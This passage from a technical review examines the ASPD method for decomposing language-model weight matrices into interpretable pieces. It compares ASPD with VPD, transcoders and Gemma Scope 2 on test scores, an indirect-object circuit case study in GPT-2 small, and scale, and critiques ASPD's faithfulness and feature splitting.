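The first is the gap between the matrix's real output and the output of the active pieces. The second is the autoencoder's error in rebuilding the activations. In practice, each error is divided by the variance of what it measures. The BatchTopK rule keeps an average of 32 latents active per token, so ASPD needs no sparsity penalty. A small extra loss revives latents that have stopped activating. A "Matryoshka" loss also requires the first sixteenth of the latents to rebuild the activations on their own, then the first eighth, and so on. According to *Announcing Gemma Scope 2*, losses of this kind reduce feature absorption, a fault in which a narrow latent takes over cases that a more general one should cover.

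The causal-importance network is the autoencoder's encoder, which processes one token at a time. An on-off switch gives no ordinary training signal, because a small change in a latent usually doesn't flip it. Unless the code uses a workaround that the paper doesn't mention, only the second error trains the latents, and the pieces have to fit whatever latents result.

The encoder reads the residual stream, the running total of activations that each layer reads from and adds to. For most matrices, it reads the stream before the matrix has acted. For the attention output matrix, it reads the stream afterwards, because attention has by then mixed in information from other tokens. The encoder's input there therefore includes part of the output it is helping to reconstruct. SPD and VPD use random masks to stop the importance network from doing some of the computing itself, as in the earlier example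 with copies around a circle, but ASPD has no such safeguard.

### One matrix in each model

The table shows what Cao and colleagues decomposed in their main comparison, with layers numbered from 0. The weight counts follow from the models' published dimensions.

| Model | Matrix | Weights in the matrix | Share of the model | Pieces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | MLP input, layer 0 | 2.4 million | 1.9% | 24,576 |
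| Gemma 2 2B | MLP output, layer 13 | 21 million | 0.8% | 36,864 |
| Qwen 3 8B | Attention output, layer 17 | 17 million | 0.2% | 36,864 |

So the result on an 8-billion-parameter model concerns 17 million weights, fewer than the 28 million Bushnaq and colleagues had decomposed in their much smaller model. Working inside a large model is still a test of the method, since the model's activations are richer and more layers separate the matrix from the final predictions. But the result doesn't show that the method can explain how the matrices of such a model work together.

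Cao and colleagues decomposed a complete set of matrices only in GPT-2 small, for a separate case study. They split each of its 72 attention and MLP matrices, which together hold about 85 million weights, into 6,144 pieces, for a total of 442,368. With 32 pieces active per matrix, an average token uses about 2,300 pieces, compared with 205 in the VPD decomposition, which covered a third as many matrices. In each layer, the query, key and value matrices share one set of latents and the other three matrices share another, so the pieces have at most 147,456 different patterns of activity.

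### How the pieces scored

On the intruder test, where guessing scores 0.20, ASPD scored 0.68 on GPT-2 small, 0.62 on Gemma and 0.57 on Qwen. It scored well above the transcoders on GPT-2 small and Gemma, and about the same as them on Qwen. Pairs of its components shared 3% or less of the tokens they were active on.

These scores provide little information about the weights, however, because they depend only on when a piece is active, and in ASPD that depends only on the latent. Replacing every piece's reading and writing directions with random ones after training would not change the scores. A high score mainly shows that the autoencoder's latents are interpretable.

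Two other tests do involve the pieces' outputs. The earlier editing test compares removing chosen pieces with removing random ones. In a matching test, Cao and colleagues paired each piece with the output latent it affected most, and a language model judged from examples whether the two had the same meaning, giving one to three points. The score is how far these pairs' points exceed those of random pairs.

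| Test and method | GPT-2 small | Gemma 2 2B | Qwen 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching, ASPD | 1.02 | 0.30 | 0.61 |
| Matching, transcoder | 0.94 | 0.27 | 0.64 |
| Matching, VPD | 0.31 | −0.02 | 0.17 |
| Editing relative to random, ASPD | 3.1 | 2.7 | 6.7 |
| Editing relative to random, transcoder | 3.0 | 4.3 | 2.5 |
| Editing relative to random, VPD | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.9 |

ASPD beat VPD on every measure in the table but had no clear advantage over transcoders in matching. Its best editing result, on Qwen, was only slightly more precise than the transcoder's. About 5.3% of the total change in the output latents fell on the latent the edit targeted, compared with 5.0% for the transcoder. ASPD's ratio is higher mainly because removing random ASPD pieces was less precise.

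Cao and colleagues don't report how accurately ASPD's pieces reproduce the matrix's output, or how much worse the model predicts text when the pieces replace the matrix. A set of pieces can be easy to label and still leave out much of what a matrix does, so without a figure for accuracy, readers can't tell whether ASPD's 32 active pieces do the same work as VPD's.

It is also unclear which part of the method helps. Adding the local error to VPD, so that its pieces also had to reproduce the matrix's output, raised the intruder scores only slightly. When importances below 0.1 were ignored, this version scored 0.38 on Gemma and 0.34 on Qwen, so part of VPD's failure on larger models seems to come from training only on final predictions. Cao and colleagues say the local error also made the pieces more diverse in all three models, but on Qwen the overlap between pieces rose from 18% to 24%.

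Cao and colleagues didn't train ASPD without the autoencoder's error, which would have tested grounding directly. The transcoder comes close to that test, but its reading directions also determine when the pieces are active, and it reads the matrix's own input instead of the residual stream. They suspect that the second difference explains the transcoder's low score on Gemma. They argue that activations inside an MLP or attention layer contain less information, which leaves many pieces almost dead. But the transcoder on Qwen also read activations from inside a layer, and it scored slightly higher than ASPD.

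### Joining pieces into larger mechanisms

To find out which pieces work together, Cao and colleagues score each pair by how strongly the first is active when the second is on, and by whether the first writes in the direction that the second reads from:

$$\text{Interact}(c_1, c_2) = \mathbb{E}\big[\,g_{t,c_2}\; g_{t,c_1}(v_{c_1} \cdot x_t)\,\big]\;(u_{c_1} \cdot v_{c_2})$$

Suppose the second piece is on for 1% of tokens, and the first has a reading of 4 on each of those tokens. The average is then 0.04, and if the two directions have a dot product of 0.5, the score is 0.02. Query and key pieces need a separate formula for each head, because they affect attention by matching each other.

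In layer 7 of GPT-2 small, for example, an MLP input piece is active on text about NBC, ABC and Fox, and its strongest partner in the MLP output matrix is active on news in general. Cao and colleagues describe this as a step from particular news organisations to the broader topic. But the score leaves out the nonlinearity that the MLP applies between the two matrices. If the first piece pushes a neuron below zero, the nonlinearity may block most of the signal included in the score. The pair is therefore a plausible lead on what the layer computes, but it isn't enough to explain it.

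### Who gets the drink

The main case study uses a sentence that interpretability researchers know well: "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". GPT-2 small correctly predicts "Mary", the indirect object. To do this for any pair of names, a model can find the name that appears twice and choose the other one. Wang and colleagues showed in 2022 which attention heads carry out these steps, but not which weights inside those heads are responsible.

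Cao and colleagues looked for ASPD pieces in one head of each main type. The table gives each head's layer and number, both counted from 0, and the researchers' descriptions of its pieces.

| Head | Known role | Pieces that direct its attention | What its output pieces signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.0 | Finds an earlier copy of the same word | "John" | This name or word is a repeat |
| 4.11 | Attends to the previous word | "Follows a name" and "names" | This word follows a name |
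| 5.5 | Attends to the word after the earlier copy | "Names" and "word after a name" | A name is repeating |
| 8.6 | Marks the repeated name as one to avoid | "Prepositions" and "names, especially repeated ones" | Avoid certain names; favour male or female pronouns |
| 9.6 | Copies the remaining name | "Prepositions and verbs linked to a person" and "names" | A woman's name comes next |
| 11.10 | Works against the copying | "Prepositions and verbs" and "names" | Push male and female names up or down |

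The circuit starts with head 4.11, which marks "went" as a word that follows a name. At the second "John", head 5.5's query matches words marked this way, so it attends to "went", while head 3.0 detects that "John" has appeared before. Output pieces from heads 5.5 and 3.0 are among the strongest inputs to two value pieces in head 8.6, which carries the information to the final "to". There, the information influences the queries of heads 9.6 and 11.10, which attend to "Mary".

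Direct edits to the weights support some of this. Removing one query piece and one key piece from head 5.5 eliminated its attention to "went". A similar edit to head 8.6 greatly weakened its attention from the final "to" to the second "John".

Cao and colleagues also tested several labels on other text, which helps check whether the labels apply beyond one famous sentence. For the induction label, they repeated a sequence of 60 random tokens and looked for pieces that were more active on the second copy. The output piece they had picked in head 5.5 ranked fifth among the pieces that read mainly or substantially from that head. On shuffled repeats, the piece from head 3.0 ranked first for repeated tokens and second for repeated names.

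The result agrees with the known circuit and adds detail within each head. Training used no information about the circuit, but the researchers then looked for pieces in the heads and at the words where Wang and colleagues had located the important steps, so the result is not an independent rediscovery. A search without that guidance might have led to a different account.

Cao and colleagues also found no piece specific to "Mary", so the recovered pieces miss something central to the task. In head 9.6, the most important value piece is active on words for women, and the output pieces favour women's names over men's. This is enough to choose between Mary and John, but not between Mary and Anna in "When Mary and Anna went to the store, Anna gave a drink to". Since the known circuit handles names in general, the pieces described so far can be only part of the mechanism. Cao and colleagues acknowledge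 that several pieces are too broad, and they didn't examine a standard variant of the task with three different names.

The researchers measured the effect of the edits only on the attention patterns for this one sentence, and they don't report whether the edited model still predicted "Mary". They also ignored a rescaling step between layers when estimating how strongly one head's pieces affect another's.

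### The faults that return

ASPD doesn't require the pieces to add up to the original matrix, and it doesn't account for inactive pieces being left partly on. For example, if a matrix multiplies one number by 3, ASPD could use two pieces that both multiply by 3, one for English text and one for German. Only one is on at a time, so the output is always right, but the pieces add up to 6. Subtracting the English piece from the original matrix leaves 0, which makes the output wrong for German text too. Subtracting both leaves −3. A small training error therefore doesn't show that the pieces are separately removable parts of the matrix.

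Random masks or a search for harmful masks would immediately expose this split. Cao and colleagues trained their VPD comparison models with both kinds of mask but tested ASPD with neither. Their edits show that removing certain pieces has some of the expected effects, but not that the inactive pieces can safely be removed in any combination. ASPD therefore lacks the kind of evidence for mechanistic faithfulness that VPD was built to provide, even if VPD provides it imperfectly.

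The English and German pieces are also an example of feature splitting. A single weight matrix is the linear map in Braun and colleagues' thought experiment, and ASPD has no more to limit splitting than a transcoder does. It used 9 times as many pieces as the matrix's rank allows for in Qwen, 16 times as many in Gemma and 32 times as many in GPT-2 small. Superposition could justify some of this excess, but we can't tell how much from the training, and the loss that revives dead latents pushes towards using them all.

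Cao and colleagues saw possible signs of splitting in GPT-2 small, where many pieces seemed to mean "word after a name" but only a few mattered for the task. They suggest the pieces may be split versions of one feature or have finer meanings that nobody has identified. They also expect that using more pieces would reveal more specific ones, such as "word after John". If so, the pieces found depend on how many the method is allowed to use, which is one of the main complaints about sparse autoencoders.

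Tying pieces to latents has other weaknesses. Sparse autoencoders trained with different random seeds learn partly different latents, and Cao and colleagues report no comparison between seeds. Their autoencoder also has to rebuild the whole residual stream, including information that the matrix doesn't use. They assume that a latent the matrix doesn't use will have a very small piece. Comparing the sizes of the pieces with the effects of removing the latents would test this, but they report no such comparison.

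Cao and colleagues defend grounding weight components in activations. They argue that the weights alone allow too many possible decompositions, and that activations show which parts of the computation the model uses. They still see value in testing whether components can be removed in any combination, but don't know whether components that pass would be better for anything except editing. They left this test out of ASPD because it had given poor results with transcoders and mixed results with VPD, and because adding it would take considerable work.

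This is a reasonable choice for someone who wants readable labels for what a matrix does, but it is much less convincing as a solution to the problems that led researchers to split weights. ASPD is closer to a sparse autoencoder with a small linear map attached to each latent than to the earlier parameter decompositions. Its good scores show that large models are easier to work with when the strict requirements are dropped, but they don't show that those requirements can be met at scale.

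### How the scale compares

*Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction* (Yan, Huang and colleagues, 2026) appeared a month before ASPD. It also splits only one matrix, the output matrix of an MLP layer, but in a larger model, Qwen3.5-27B. The method approximates a matrix $W$ as a product $AB$, where most entries of both $A$ and $B$ are zero. Each piece is again a rank-one path, but it reads from only a few inputs and writes to only a few outputs. All the pieces act on every input, because no network switches them on and off, and researchers pick out the ones that matter for a task afterwards.

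Yan and colleagues needed only 2,048 tokens of text to split the 27B model's matrix with almost no change in the model's loss. They also split all the attention and MLP matrices of GPT-2 small, but there the errors accumulated and the loss was 3.90. Fine-tuning the nonzero entries lowered it to 3.44 but moved the result further from a plain factorisation of the original weights. Because the pieces aren't selective, the method isn't meant to achieve minimality in the sense used for APD and its successors.

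Yan and colleagues also tried VPD on a single matrix of GPT-2 small, but even after 1.6 billion tokens, its loss was still too far from the original model's to compare circuits fairly. A modified version, trained to match the matrix's output, came close enough. With 12,288 pieces on the 27B model's matrix, this version raised the loss by only 0.0018. Like ASPD, it uses a local error and leaves out the random and harmful masks, so its results are weak evidence that VPD itself can work at that size.

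Activation dictionaries cover far more of the models they describe. Google DeepMind (2025) announced Gemma Scope 2 in December, a public collection of sparse autoencoders and transcoders for every layer of the Gemma 3 models, which range from 270 million to 27 billion parameters (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025, *Gemma Scope 2 Technical Paper*). Most have about 16,000 or 256,000 latents, and some autoencoders have a million.

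| Work | Largest model | What it covers in that model |
|---|---|---|
| Bushnaq and colleagues | 67 million parameters | All 24 attention and MLP matrices |
| Cao and colleagues | 8 billion | One matrix |
| Yan and colleagues | 27 billion | One matrix |
| McDougall and colleagues | 27 billion | Activations in every layer |

Gemma Scope 2 covers every layer, but its single-layer dictionaries don't by themselves show how computation runs across layers. McDougall and colleagues also list feature splitting and reconstruction error among the open problems. They trained cross-layer transcoders only for the two smallest models, with 270 million and 1 billion parameters. A cross-layer transcoder's parameter count grows with the square of the number of layers, because latents in each layer need output directions for all later ones.

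Single-layer transcoders are now fairly routine. *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph* describes using 32 GPUs to train one for each MLP layer under study in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) reports that training five transcoders on all layers of Gemma 3 4B took about 140 GPU-hours in total. Its subtitle claims that many transcoder features are "neurons in disguise", which would make such coverage less useful.

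Memory alone wouldn't stop someone from applying ASPD to a whole large model. With 36,864 pieces for each matrix, the pieces for all of Qwen 3 8B would contain about 100 billion numbers, roughly twelve times as many as the model. The existing transcoders with 256,000 latents for the largest Gemma 3 model contain even more, about 170 billion. ASPD could also train the matrices separately, since it compares outputs one matrix at a time. Checking that the pieces still work together would be harder, because errors in one layer change the inputs to the next, and testing removals in any combination requires running the whole model.
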